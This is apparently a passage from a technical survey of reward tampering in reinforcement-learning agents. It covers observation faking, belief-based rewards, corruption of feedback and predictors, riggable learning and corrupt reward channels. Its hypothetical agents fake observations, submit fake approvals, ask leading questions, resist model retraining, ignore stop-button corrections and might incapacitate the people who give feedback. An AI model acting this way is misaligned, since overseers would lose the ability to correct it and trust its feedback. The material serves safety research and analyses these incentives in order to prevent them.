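Even the assumption that a suitable policy exists can fail. In a random or unfamiliar world, a policy can do the task reliably only if its observations provide some information about the features that matter. For example, a robot with no sensor that responds to dirt might not be able to clean a room reliably.

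A more practical history-based function would penalise signs of faking. If it recognised taping up the picture and then gave 0 at every step, the agent in the three-step example would go back to work. But the agent could still fake its observations if it found one method that the function missed.

### Rewards based on beliefs

Designers can base the reward on what the agent believes about the world, instead of listing ways to fake an observation. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) illustrates this with his dogs, which are out of sight but which he believes are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He cares about how they are, and judges this from his mental model of the world, not from what he currently sees. A delusion that hid their condition from him would not help him look after them.

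An agent that tapes a picture over its camera can know that it has done so. If its model of the world is good, it will still believe that the job is unfinished, however realistic the picture looks. In the three-step example, applying the current reward function to this belief gives 0.1 per step, so faking scores 0.3 in total.

| Plan | Total of the reward signals | Current reward function applied to observations | Current reward function applied to beliefs |
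|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Rewriting the reward function | 3.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Taping up the picture | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.3 |

Hibbard's agent first spends a training period learning a model $q$ of its environment, choosing the model with the best combination of simplicity and fit to its history. The model contains internal states $z$ that the agent may not observe directly. The utility of a history $h$ is then an average over these states, weighted by their probabilities:

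$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h,z).$$

The history includes the agent's actions as well as its observations. Without the actions, the agent could not take into account that it had covered its own camera.

The designers must write the utility function before they know what the learned model will look like. Hibbard suggests describing what they care about and letting the agent find the matching part of its model. For example, a utility function that gives 1 when John Smith is healthy requires the agent to recognise John Smith and work out his health. If nothing in the model matches the description, the agent may fail. Hibbard accepts that his approach won't work in arbitrary environments, but expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write suitable descriptions.

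#### Hibbard's two examples

Hibbard tests the idea on two tiny worlds. The first has three yes-or-no variables that follow a fixed pattern, except that one of them has a 1 per cent chance of flipping at each step. The agent sees two of them and scores 1 whenever its action matches the third, hidden variable. It can also replace both of its observations with values it chooses.

Proposition 3 is that this agent will not fake its observations. The hidden variable always copies the value that one of the visible variables had a step earlier, so an agent that keeps watching can match it every time. If the agent fakes its observations, it has to rely on the pattern and cannot see when a flip breaks the pattern. Its guesses become less accurate and eventually no better than chance. The utility of a guess is the probability that it is right, so the agent expects lower utility from faking.

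In the second world, the utility depends on a variable that the agent can see directly. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new random value. The agent scores 1 if its previous action matches the present value. It can predict the value at three steps out of four and has to guess at the other, for an average of

$$\tfrac34 \times 1 + \tfrac14 \times \tfrac12 = 0.875.$$

If the agent always fakes its observations, it loses track of the variable and scores 0.5 on average. If it were instead scored only on its observations, it would have an incentive to fake them, since it could always make the fake observation match its previous action and score 1.

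Hibbard acknowledges that these examples do not prove the result for a broad class of agents. The agents also keep observing only because they need new information. In a deterministic world, an agent that had learned an accurate model would no longer gain from observing, so the need for information would not give it a reason to avoid the box. It would also have no reason to use the box as long as its beliefs stayed accurate.

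The approach depends on the agent having an accurate model. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, replies that an agent with an inaccurate model would have much simpler problems. For example, it might mistake a pistol for a hair dryer and shoot itself while drying its hair. But a model can be accurate enough for everyday work and still be wrong about faking. A robot that has never seen a taped picture might treat whatever its camera shows as the room. Its beliefs would then be based on the picture, and faking would again score 3.0.

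#### Changing people instead of observations

An agent with accurate beliefs about the world may still have a reason to change the people whose judgements determine its reward. Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, treats this as a separate problem from self-delusion. His proposed agent uses its model to simulate how people would value a course of events before an action and how they would value the same events after it. If the action has made people easier to please, the agent gives it a value of 0.

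Suppose people would value an outcome at 0.4, but after the agent has influenced them they would value the same outcome at 0.9. The increase comes from the change in the people, so the agent gets no credit for the action. The strictest version of the rule allows no such increase at any later time, while two weaker versions use the average difference and its trend. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that the agent would generalise this rule correctly to future actions. He thinks designers may have to settle for an estimate of the probability that it would.

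### When the predictive model changes

Everitt and colleagues examine the incentives created by Hibbard's idea of basing rewards on beliefs. They assume that the agent uses a model to predict its observations. The model summarises the relevant parts of the history in a belief state $b_t$, which may be a list of probabilities or the internal state of a neural network. The reward function takes this belief state as input.

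Two models can represent the same belief differently. Suppose a room is either clean or dirty, and the agent is 90 per cent sure that it is clean. One model might store this belief as $(0.9, 0.1)$ and another as $(0.1, 0.9)$. A reward function that returns the first number rewards a clean room under the first model. After a switch to the second model, it gives only 0.1 for the same belief and 0.9 when the agent is 90 per cent sure that the room is dirty. The agent now has an incentive to make the room dirty, even though neither the room nor the reward function has changed.

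The model might change because the agent corrupts it, or simply because it receives more training. A corruption-aware planner can predict how the change would affect its later actions, so the path

$$a_1 \to \theta^{PM}_2 \to a_2 \to b_3 \to r_3$$

gives it a possible reason to interfere. Here $\theta^{PM}_2$ is the predictive model at step 2, while the beliefs $b_3$ and the reward $r_3$ are the ones that the present model would produce.

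Claim 8 is that a corruption-aware planner with belief-based rewards may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model. It may therefore resist training that would make its predictions more accurate. The agent could also protect its aims by matching any change to the model with a change to the reward function.

Claim 9 is that a corruption-unaware planner has no instrumental goal to influence its predictive model. It plans as if its current model will guide all its future actions. Its designers must also make it assume that its future selves will not use their new models as information about the world. Both claims assume that the reward function is fixed and that the predictive model and its beliefs are private.

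Claim 9 also suggests that a robot with a corruption-unaware planner would gain nothing by editing its own memory to say that the room was tidy. The planner scores the future using the beliefs that its current model would form, and that model can predict that the room will be untidy despite the edited memory.

The unaware planner accepts further training, but its reward function can still misread the new beliefs. Whoever trains the model has to check that the reward function still works with it.

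*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) proposes a way to make this check part of training for small neural networks that learn to avoid harming people in simulated worlds. Harm depends on what happens to the person, not on a report about it. A separate component, the readout, judges possible actions from the network's internal representation. After each proposed training step, the system tries to find a new readout that still makes all the required judgements by a set margin, and rejects the step if it cannot.

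In one experiment, Balogh trained the networks to represent a harmless and a harmful response more and more alike. The networks protected by the rule completed all 270 speech episodes without a harmful word. The designers of these small worlds can list the judgements to preserve, which would be much harder for an agent in the real world. The method also needs a truthful witness to make the person's state observable, so faked evidence remains a problem.

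### What the beliefs have to contain

Claim 9 does not by itself guarantee that the agent will do its task. Everitt and colleagues add that the reward function must correctly determine from the agent's beliefs whether the task is complete. If it misclassifies some belief states, the agent may have an incentive to bring about those states. A stable model at least keeps the relationship between the world and the agent's beliefs fixed, so designers can in principle learn to interpret those beliefs.

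The observations must also be able to reveal progress on the task, because a belief state summarises the history and cannot contain information that the history lacks. For the same reason, a history-based reward can express any task that a belief-based reward can. The advantage of beliefs is that the agent has already worked out which parts of a long history matter.

Even when the history contains the information, a model trained only to predict observations may not keep it. In the gridworld with fake diamonds, the agent's view clears if the agent tries to add a fifth fake. The real diamonds may therefore affect later observations, so storing their positions can improve the model's predictions. If the fakes were permanent and covered the whole view, the real diamonds would no longer affect any future observation, and the model could discard their positions without making worse predictions.

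Designers can reduce this problem by giving a reward only when it is clear that the agent has finished the task. An agent that covered its camera halfway through would then get no reward, so it would have a reason to keep the evidence visible. Feedback from people who can inspect the room themselves might provide another check.

Current systems have something similar to a belief state. *ARB4WM* (2026) describes agents in the Dreamer family, which compress each observation into a latent state, a set of numbers inside the network. The agents use this state to choose actions, estimate their value and imagine possible futures. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) describes planners that compress the current observation, then search for a good sequence of actions by predicting how the latent state will change. A reward function could take these latent states as input.

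Both papers are about attacks on such systems rather than agents that fool themselves, but they are relevant because the latent state depends on observations that may be false. In a Dreamer-style agent, the latent state also depends on the previous latent state and action, so the network could in principle learn to represent that a picture is false when the agent has just taped it up, though a trained network might not do this.

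*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) studies robots with classifiers that read a world model's latent state and detect dangers such as overheating or a spill, so that the planner can avoid them. An ordinary state estimator can represent uncertainty about a temperature it cannot measure, because its designers included temperature in its state. A latent model learns what to represent from its observations, so if they contain no information about temperature, it may not represent temperature at all. The paper demonstrates such failures and ways to reduce them on robot hardware, in two tasks inspired by cooking. A reward function that reads the same kind of latent state would have the same problem, since it cannot reward a result that the model does not represent.

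## Reward functions that keep learning from people

Designers can rarely write a good reward function before the agent starts work, so they may let people correct it while the agent runs. Everitt and Hutter model this with a reward predictor, a component that uses data from people to learn a reward function that scores the agent's actions and observations. The data might be demonstrations, stories or statements that one outcome is better than another.

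Feedback from people gives some protection against faked observations. An agent that tapes a picture of a clean floor over its camera may get a high score from the predictor for a while, but people who can see the room can report that the floor is still dirty. The predictor then learns to give the picture a low score, and the agent has to start cleaning or find another way to fake its observations. How well this works depends on how quickly the predictor learns and how many ways of faking the agent can find.

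The protection fails if the agent can corrupt the feedback too. Everitt and Hutter imagine AIgov, a program that manages a city's water, electricity, traffic and public spending, and learns what residents want from a web form. While experimenting with a better form, it discovers that it can submit as many preferences as it likes. It starts submitting approvals of everything it does, including these submissions, and the residents' real preferences have less and less influence.

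Genuine feedback can mislead the predictor as well. A robot that can make paper clips more easily than pencils could ask its supervisor a leading question that is likely to get the answer "paper clips". Unless the predictor accounts for the question's wording, it will wrongly learn that the supervisor prefers paper clips.

A reward-signal optimiser has an incentive to corrupt the feedback, the predictor and the predictor's output. Simulation optimisation protects the predictor and its output, as it did for a fixed reward function. But simulated futures now contain feedback that people haven't given yet, so designers have to decide whether the predictor should learn from it before scoring those futures.

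### Three ways to treat simulated feedback

Let $d_{<t}$ be the feedback received before step $t$, and let $d_{t:k}$ be the simulated feedback from step $t$ to step $k$. $\mathrm{RP}_t(h_k \mid d)$ is the score that the current predictor gives the history $h_k$ after learning from the feedback $d$. Everitt and Hutter define three reward functions:

$$R^{\mathrm{stat}}_t = \mathrm{RP}_t(h_k \mid d_{<t}), \qquad R^{\mathrm{dyn}}_t = \mathrm{RP}_t(h_k \mid d_{<t}\,d_{t:k}),$$

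$$R^{\mathrm{count}}_t = \sum_{\tilde d_{1:k}} P\big(\tilde d_{1:k} \mid do(\pi_1 = \pi^{\mathrm{default}})\big)\,\mathrm{RP}_t(h_k \mid \tilde d_{1:k}).$$

The stationary function, $R^{\mathrm{stat}}_t$, ignores simulated feedback and uses only what people have already said. The dynamic function, $R^{\mathrm{dyn}}_t$, lets the predictor learn from the simulated feedback first. The counterfactual function, $R^{\mathrm{count}}_t$, replaces all feedback, past and future, with what people would have said if the agent had followed a fixed default policy from the start. $P$ is the agent's estimate of how likely each possible set of counterfactual feedback is, given the simulated history.

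In the three-step example, suppose the predictor has learned to give working 0.6 per step and idling 0.1. It gives 0.8 to a faster method that uses stolen parts, because nobody has given feedback against stealing. If the agent steals, people will object during the first step, and their feedback will lower the score for stealing to 0. The agent could also idle and submit fake feedback that rates idling at 1. Under the default policy, it would only show people a list of possible plans and record their opinions.

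| Plan | Stationary | Dynamic | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Stealing parts | 2.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Idling and faking feedback | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.3 |

With the stationary function, the agent steals. Its model may correctly predict that people will object, but the predictor doesn't use that prediction, so the agent stops stealing only when it plans again after people have objected. With the dynamic function, it avoids stealing but fakes the feedback. Only the counterfactual function makes working the best plan, and that result depends on the default policy. If the default were to sit in an empty room, nobody would mention stealing, and the plan to steal might still score 2.4.

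A model-free agent's objective is closest to the dynamic function, because the agent learns from rewards produced by a predictor already trained on the latest feedback.

### Why a corruption-aware planner may want to stop the feedback

With the stationary function, each new piece of feedback changes the reward function the agent will use at later steps. A corruption-aware planner predicts this change and has the same reason to prevent it as it had to avoid the user in the grid of rocks and diamonds.

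Everitt and Hutter call this incentive worrying because the agent could act on it by incapacitating the people who give feedback. It could also damage the predictor so that it stops learning. Either action would leave the agent with a fixed reward function and whatever mistakes it contains. Everitt and Hutter conclude that only corruption-unaware planners should use the stationary function.

An unaware planner lets the user speak, but it has no reason to ask what the user wants.

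The dynamic function removes the conflict between the agent's present and later aims. An agent that expects the user to ask for diamonds already accounts for that feedback when it scores the future, so it can start gathering diamonds at once. It can be corruption-aware and protect its predictor from damage without having an incentive to stop the predictor from learning. The remaining problem is that the agent has an incentive to choose what feedback the user will give.

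### Direct and indirect incentives

An agent might corrupt its feedback because it wants the predictor to learn something false, or because the corruption comes with an action it likes for another reason. Everitt and Hutter call the first a direct incentive and the second an indirect one. To separate them, they compare two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that produce the same actions and observations with the same probabilities but different feedback. For example, both might clean the floor the same way, but only one also submits fake praise.

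Ordinary policies can't always be matched like this, because faking praise usually takes an action. Everitt and Hutter therefore let each policy choose an ordinary action and, separately, how to corrupt the feedback. Two policies match if they give actions and observations the same probabilities in every environment the agent considers possible and for every possible true reward function. Under Definition 23, the agent has a direct data-corruption incentive if it assigns different values to two matching policies. Every other incentive to corrupt the data is indirect.

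Their Example 32 shows that a direct incentive can arise with a very simple predictor that works like a lookup table. People send it histories with their rewards. When the agent asks about a history in the table, the predictor returns the latest reward recorded for that history. For any other history, it returns the average of all the rewards in the table.

Suppose the true reward of every history is below 1/2, and that people always report it accurately. If the agent leaves the table alone, every score is below 1/2. The corrupting policy adds an entry at each step that gives the current history a reward of 1. With the dynamic function, the values are

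$$V^{\mathrm{honest}} \le \frac{1}{2(1-\gamma)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad V^{\mathrm{corrupt}} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

The printed sums omit the discount factor, but the totals include it. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the corrupt policy has a value of 10 and the honest policy has a value of at most 5, although both do the same things in the world.

A better predictor might penalise the first few fake entries. But Everitt and Hutter expect many practical predictors to be fooled if the agent keeps up the deception long enough, and the later gains may outweigh the early penalties. A predictor that learned more slowly would reduce those gains, but people would also be less able to correct it when the agent fakes its observations.

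### Four theorems about direct incentives

Everitt and Hutter prove that four designs have no direct incentive. In each theorem, they take two policies matched as in Definition 23 and show that the agent values them equally.

| Theorem | Reward function | Planner | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | Stationary | Unaware | None |
| 27 | Dynamic | Aware or unaware | Agent and predictor share the same Bayesian beliefs |
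| 28 | Dynamic | Aware or unaware | The policies pass a corruption test |
| 29 | Counterfactual | Aware or unaware | The agent can predict the feedback under the default policy |

In Theorem 26, the score depends only on the history and feedback that people have already given. The two policies lead to the same histories with the same probabilities, so their expected scores are equal.

The same calculation would work for an aware planner if the two policies still led to the same later actions. Usually they won't, because the planner will plan again later, using whatever feedback it has received by then. Different feedback leads to different actions, which the planner scores by its present standards.

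In Theorem 27, the predictor is part of the agent's own reasoning. The agent has beliefs about the true reward function $\dot R$ and scores a history by its expected true reward:

$$\mathrm{RP}(h_k \mid d_{1:k}) = \sum_{\dot R} \xi(\dot R \mid h_k, d_{1:k})\,\dot R(h_k).$$

A Bayesian agent can't plan to move its beliefs in a chosen direction. Suppose it assigns a 50 per cent chance to the user wanting rocks. If it asks, it expects to become certain either way with equal probability, so its average future belief is still 50 per cent. If it writes the answer "rocks" itself, its belief doesn't change, because it takes into account where the answer came from. The proof averages over all possible feedback, which leaves only the joint probability of the history and the true reward function. The agent's policy can't change the true reward function, and the matched policies lead to the same histories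 under each possible reward function.

Theorem 28 allows a separate Bayesian predictor that may be more gullible than the agent. The agent may use a policy only if it expects the predictor's belief to stay the same on average. Writing the answer "rocks" would certainly move a gullible predictor from 50 to 100 per cent, so that policy is ruled out. For permitted policies, the proof can replace the predictor's average future belief with its present one, which removes the simulated feedback from the calculation.

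The test can also reject honest learning. If the agent already knows that the user wants diamonds but the predictor's belief doesn't reflect this, any policy that lets the user speak will move that belief in a foreseeable direction. Everitt and Hutter suggest comparing the expected belief with the belief under a default policy instead.

The proof also needs a stricter test than the one in the main text. The predictor's expected belief must stay the same for each sequence of actions and observations, not just on average. If the agent's camera shows the user frowning before the feedback arrives, the frown makes bad feedback more likely, so even an innocent policy could fail this test.

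In the proof of Theorem 29, the feedback that trains the predictor comes from the default policy, so the agent can't change it by corrupting the real feedback. The real feedback could still be evidence about what people would have said under the default policy, but the agent's expected future beliefs equal its present ones, so this effect averages out. Of the four proofs, only this one needs the matched policies to behave alike in each environment, not just on average over the agent's beliefs.

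#### How much the theorems rule out

Everitt and Hutter call the setup "somewhat contrived". An agent whose policy leaves the feedback alone will usually learn more about the true reward function than one whose policy corrupts it, and a sensible agent would use that knowledge to choose better actions. The two policies would then no longer match, so keeping them matched requires the agent to leave that knowledge unused. At least one of the two policies is therefore typically one that no optimal agent would choose.

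In practice, a Bayesian agent of the kind in Theorem 27 will generally prefer informative feedback, which often means uncorrupted feedback. The theorem shows only that such an agent gains nothing from false feedback if everything else stays the same, so it doesn't prove this preference.

Example 33 shows what can happen when everything else does not stay the same. In it, an action $a'$ corrupts the next batch of feedback by adding entries that give a reward of 1 for taking $a'$ again. An agent with the stationary function doesn't take $a'$ in order to produce these entries, because it ignores future feedback when it plans. But if it takes $a'$ by accident, the entries become part of its past feedback, which the stationary function uses. If other actions score 0.6 and $a'$ now scores 1, the agent takes $a'$ again, which produces more of these entries. It may repeat the action forever, as long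 as the predicted rewards after $a'$ are not much lower than those after other actions.

Theorem 26 applies at every step to an unaware planner with this function. The planner prefers $a'$ because of the action's score, so its incentive is indirect.

People can weaken the loop by giving the predictor feedback about $a'$ in advance. If this feedback gives $a'$ a reward of 0, the agent may never try it. If it also gives low rewards to many histories that contain $a'$, and good rewards to histories without it, the agent may stop after taking $a'$ once by accident. This requires decoupled data, meaning feedback about situations other than the present one. But a more powerful action could also overwrite the earlier feedback, and Everitt and Hutter point out that one can always define such an action.

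### Learning about a reward function the agent cannot change

In 2021, Everitt and colleagues reanalysed two of these designs using causal influence diagrams. The first, direct learning, is the Bayesian design of Theorem 27. The agent tries to maximise $\theta_*$, the reward function that its users intend. It never observes $\theta_*$, and feedback is only evidence about it. The agent can't tamper with $\theta_*$, since nothing it does affects what the users intended, but it might still tamper with the evidence.

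Claim 4 is that the agent's only possible instrumental goal for the feedback is to make it more informative about the intended reward function. This requires the three assumptions behind Claim 2, applied to the feedback instead of the implemented reward function. Every path from the feedback to a reward then passes through the agent's own later decisions, so, as with the photograph of the junction, the agent benefits from better information and gains nothing from false information. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, a direct learner that knows the user is trustworthy goes to the user as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds. If the grid also contained an unreliable source of feedback, the agent would not change its beliefs in response to that source.

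The second design uses the counterfactual reward function, with a safe policy $\pi^{\mathrm{safe}}$ as the default. By Claim 5, which uses the original three assumptions, the agent's only possible instrumental goal for the real reward function is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one. Suppose the safe policy in the grid is to walk to the user and stay there. Once the agent has learned how the user changes the settings, it can work out that the settings would now reward diamonds if it had followed that policy, and gather diamonds without visiting the user.

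Both claims are weaker than Claim 3, under which a corruption-unaware planner has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function. A direct or counterfactual learner may still have an incentive to gather information, and the claims don't limit how it does so.

### Riggable and influenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives general definitions of a learning process that the agent can't manipulate. The agent has a prior $\xi$ over which environment $\mu$ it is in. After the agent acts for $n$ steps, a learning process $\rho$ assigns probabilities to reward functions from the complete history $h_n$. The agent maximises its expected score under the reward function it ends up with, much as an agent with the dynamic function does.

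A learning process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on the environment, and the history serves only as evidence about which environment the agent is in. Formally, there must be a rule $\eta$, which assigns probabilities to reward functions in each environment, such that

$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi).$$

A process is unriggable if the agent's policy can't change the reward function it expects to learn. Let $e_\rho(h_n)$ be the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after the history $h_n$. At every earlier history $h_m$, the sum

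$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\,e_\rho(h_n)$$

must be the same for every policy $\pi$. If it isn't, the process is riggable.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. Banking is easier, so the reward function for banking gives 10, while the one for medicine gives 1. The child's beliefs about the parents determine how the learning process should be classified.

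| The child's beliefs | Learning process |
|---|---|
| The parents agree, and each answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Riggable |

In the first case, asking either parent reveals a fact that was already settled. In the third, the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask. In the second, both parents offer the same odds, so the child can't favour banking by choosing between them, but the choice can still change the answer. In a possible world where the mother would say banker and the father doctor, no single rule $\eta$ that treats the correct career as a fact about that world can match both answers.

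Unriggable learning can still go badly wrong. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent will play chess as white or black, and the agent is supposed to get a reward of 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins instead. Each reward function still has a probability of 1/2, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap because losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

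#### The theorem linking the two properties

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The agent's expected future belief about its environment equals its present belief, so if the reward function depends only on the environment, the expected reward function can't depend on the policy.

Theorem 4 of Armstrong and colleagues is a partial converse. Every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, usually over a larger set of environments, that gives the same predictions about observations and the same average reward function after every history. The larger set can contain every deterministic environment, each of which specifies what the agent would observe after any sequence of actions, including sequences it never tries. This leaves enough freedom to assign each environment a reward function so that the averages match those of the original process, which the proof does one step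 at a time.

In the second version of the career example, the original four environments are enough. The construction assigns $\tfrac32 R_B - \tfrac12 R_D$ to the world where both parents say banker, and $\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D$ to each world where they disagree, where $R_B$ and $R_D$ are the banker's and doctor's reward functions. If the mother says banker, the father is equally likely to agree or disagree, and the average of the two corresponding reward functions is $R_B$.

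Few people would describe these mixtures as the correct career. The two processes also have the same value function, so they lead to the same optimal behaviour. The chess agent's unriggable process therefore has an uninfluenceable counterpart under which swapping the reward functions and losing on purpose is still optimal. An uninfluenceable process guarantees that the reward function depends on facts outside the agent's control, but designers still have to choose the right facts.

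#### What riggable agents give up

An agent with a riggable learning process may accept a loss under every reward function it might learn. In the third version of the career example, suppose asking the mother also lowers the reward by 1, whichever career is correct. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 available after asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts such a guaranteed loss, and that any riggable process leads to one after some relabelling of its reward functions.

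Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents with Q-learning on a small grid containing the two parents, money for a banker and a stethoscope for a doctor. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. The standard agent learns its reward function from whichever parent it asks first, and stays undecided if it asks neither. The counterfactual agent uses the answer it would have received under a default policy of walking to the mother. The researchers treat the mother's answer as correct.

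| Parents' answers | What the standard agent learns to do | Its own estimate | Correct reward | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent, equal odds | Asks the father, who is nearer, and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

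In the first row, the standard agent wastes four moves getting an answer that is already certain. In the second row, it does better by its own estimate if it doesn't ask, because it can count half of the banker's 10 while it remains undecided. When the parents were certain to agree but either answer was possible, both agents learned to ask the father and earned 5.2.

The scoring favours the counterfactual agent, because its default policy produces the answer that counts as correct. If its default had been to ask the father, it would have done worse whenever the parents disagreed. But the result in the second row doesn't depend on the default, because both parents give the same answer there and the standard agent still avoids hearing it.

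### The costs of uninfluenceable learning

A direct learner needs a likelihood function, which specifies how probable each piece of feedback is under each possible intended reward function. Everitt and colleagues explain that the agent can't learn this function from data within the model because it never observes the intended reward, so the designers have to supply it. Designers commonly assume that people are approximately rational, meaning that they are more likely to take actions that better serve their aims. Feedback that the agent has tampered with may not follow this pattern, so the agent may draw the wrong conclusion from it.

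Even honest people may not behave as the designers' model assumes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) lists earlier methods that infer rewards more accurately by allowing for people's uncertainty or mistakes, and notes that they all assume a person's way of acting stays the same. This assumption would be false for someone still finding out what they like.

A wrong likelihood function can also make the agent ignore corrections. Suppose the function assigns the same probability to a person pressing the stop button whether the agent is doing well or badly. A press then gives the agent no information, so a direct learner keeps going. Ignoring the press does no harm if it was a mistake, but an agent with a wrong likelihood function can't tell a mistaken press from a real correction.

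The counterfactual design doesn't need the designers to supply a likelihood function if the agent can learn how people change its reward function and people would change it in the same way under the safe policy. The agent can still ignore a real correction if people would not have made it under the safe policy. It also can't ask for the information it needs and then use the answer directly. Everitt and Hutter suggest a default policy that seeks knowledge, or one that acts at random, to make useful feedback more likely. Simulating that feedback and training the predictor on it adds computation to planning, in principle at every step.

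*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* gives an earlier example of this design. A robot is supposed to give wristbands to adults at a concert, and it later earns reward by selling drinks to people who wear them. It gives everyone a wristband so that it can sell more drinks. If its reward depends instead on who would have had a wristband under a policy of always checking identity cards, it gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults. According to the paper, however, this method is unsuitable where people are supposed to have actual control over the agent, because their real decisions no longer set its goal.

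Claims 4 and 5 also allow the agent to seek information by harmful means. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates its user to find out what they want. The answers might be truthful and informative, so neither claim rules this out. A reward function that gave enough weight to the user's wellbeing could make the interrogation a bad plan, but the agent would have to know this before it started.

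An agent that expects its reward function to change can plan for several possible ones at once. Everitt and colleagues think this may make it more careful about side effects than a corruption-unaware planner, which acts fully on its current reward function until somebody corrects it.

Uninfluenceable learning also conflicts with fixing mistakes later. Armstrong and colleagues write that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To avoid this, designers would have to decide many things in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

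Everitt and colleagues propose a compromise in which the agent learns by one of the uninfluenceable methods but plans as if nobody will ever change the learning process, so it has no incentive to resist such a change. If the learning causes problems, the agent's users can replace the process with one that always returns the current reward function, which turns the agent into an ordinary corruption-unaware simulation optimiser. Until they do, the agent can anticipate their feedback. But it also has no incentive to stop a hacker from changing its learning process.

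## Inferring the reward function from a corrupt signal

Simulation optimisation requires a reward function that the agent can run on simulated futures. The household robot whose owner rewards it by remote control has no such function, only a record of the rewards it has received, some of which may be wrong. If the robot could work out from this record what its owner wants, it could use that to score simulated futures. Whether it can depends on what it can assume about the errors.

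### Corrupt-reward decision processes

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* describes this problem as a corrupt-reward Markov decision process, which is an ordinary MDP with two reward functions. The true reward $\dot R(s)$ is what the designers want the agent to collect in state $s$, and the observed reward $\hat R(s)$ is what the agent receives there. A corruption function $C_s$ connects the two:

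$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s)).$$

In most states, $C_s$ may leave the reward unchanged. In one of the paper's examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward, so $C_s$ turns every true reward into 1 there. The robot knows which state it is in but doesn't know which rewards are true.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues measure performance by regret, the true reward that an agent misses compared with an agent that knew everything from the start. If $\dot G_t(\mu,\pi)$ is the expected total of true rewards up to step $t$ when policy $\pi$ runs in process $\mu$, then

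$$\mathrm{Reg}(\mu,\pi,t) = \max_{\pi'} \dot G_t(\mu,\pi') - \dot G_t(\mu,\pi).$$

The worst-case regret is the largest regret over all the processes that the agent considers possible, including the unlikely ones.

Theorem 11 is a "no free lunch" result. If any true reward function can occur with any corruption function, the worst-case regret of every policy is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image in which a true reward of $x$ becomes $1-x$, and adjusts the corruption function so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent therefore behaves identically in both worlds, and its true rewards in the two add up to 1 per step.

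Suppose baking cakes has a true reward of 1 and showering 0 in one world, and the reverse in the mirror world. A robot that bakes for a fraction $x$ of its time and showers for the rest averages a true reward of $x$ in the first world and $1-x$ in the second, so it loses at least half the available reward in one of them. No strategy has a better worst case than tossing a coin. More experience doesn't help, because both worlds keep producing the same observed rewards.

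### Two explanations of the same rewards

To get further, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues assume that corruption is limited and that the environment is easy. Some states may be known to be safe, such as those in which the robot is back in the lab, and at most $q$ of the other, risky states are corrupt. In an easy environment, the agent can reach every state and stay in any of them, and high rewards are common enough that at least half of the risky states have a true reward of 1/2 or more.

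They then consider two agents. One is a reward-signal optimiser. The other is a Bayesian agent that maximises the expected true reward and uses the observed reward only as evidence. By Theorem 16, there are easy environments with limited corruption in which both agents have a long-run regret of

$$1 - \frac{1}{|S^{\mathrm{risky}}|}$$

per step, where $|S^{\mathrm{risky}}|$ is the number of risky states. The conference version prints the total number of states here, which is the same only if no state is safe.

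The proof needs only two corrupt states. Take four risky states and two possible explanations of their rewards.

| State | Observed reward | True reward if no state is corrupt | True reward if A and D are corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

Both explanations fit every reward the agent will ever receive. A Bayesian agent that thinks corruption is unlikely goes to D and stays there. If A and D are corrupt, it gets 0.25 per step instead of 1, a loss of 0.75. With a hundred states rather than four, the loss could be 0.99.

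An agent with a more suspicious prior, one that distrusts perfect scores, might settle in C, but it can still be wrong because the same observations are compatible with A and C being the corrupt pair. Whichever state the agent comes to prefer, that state has the lowest true reward under some explanation with at most two corrupt states. The proof covers every prior except those that never single out one state as the best.

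The theorem concerns the worst case. If the agent correctly assigns the second explanation a probability of 1 per cent, staying in D earns it an average reward of 0.9925 per step. But the worst case is more likely than it looks, because an agent that searches for high rewards is drawn to states where a fault has inflated the reward. For example, the house robot ends up in the shower because its sensor fails there.

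### Cross-checking with decoupled data

In the table, the agent learns about D only while it is in D, so no other observation can contradict a false reward there. Decoupled data removes this restriction by giving the agent in state $s$ a report $\hat R_s(s')$ on the reward of some randomly chosen state $s'$. For example, while the house robot is in the kitchen, a person might tell it that standing in the shower is worthless.

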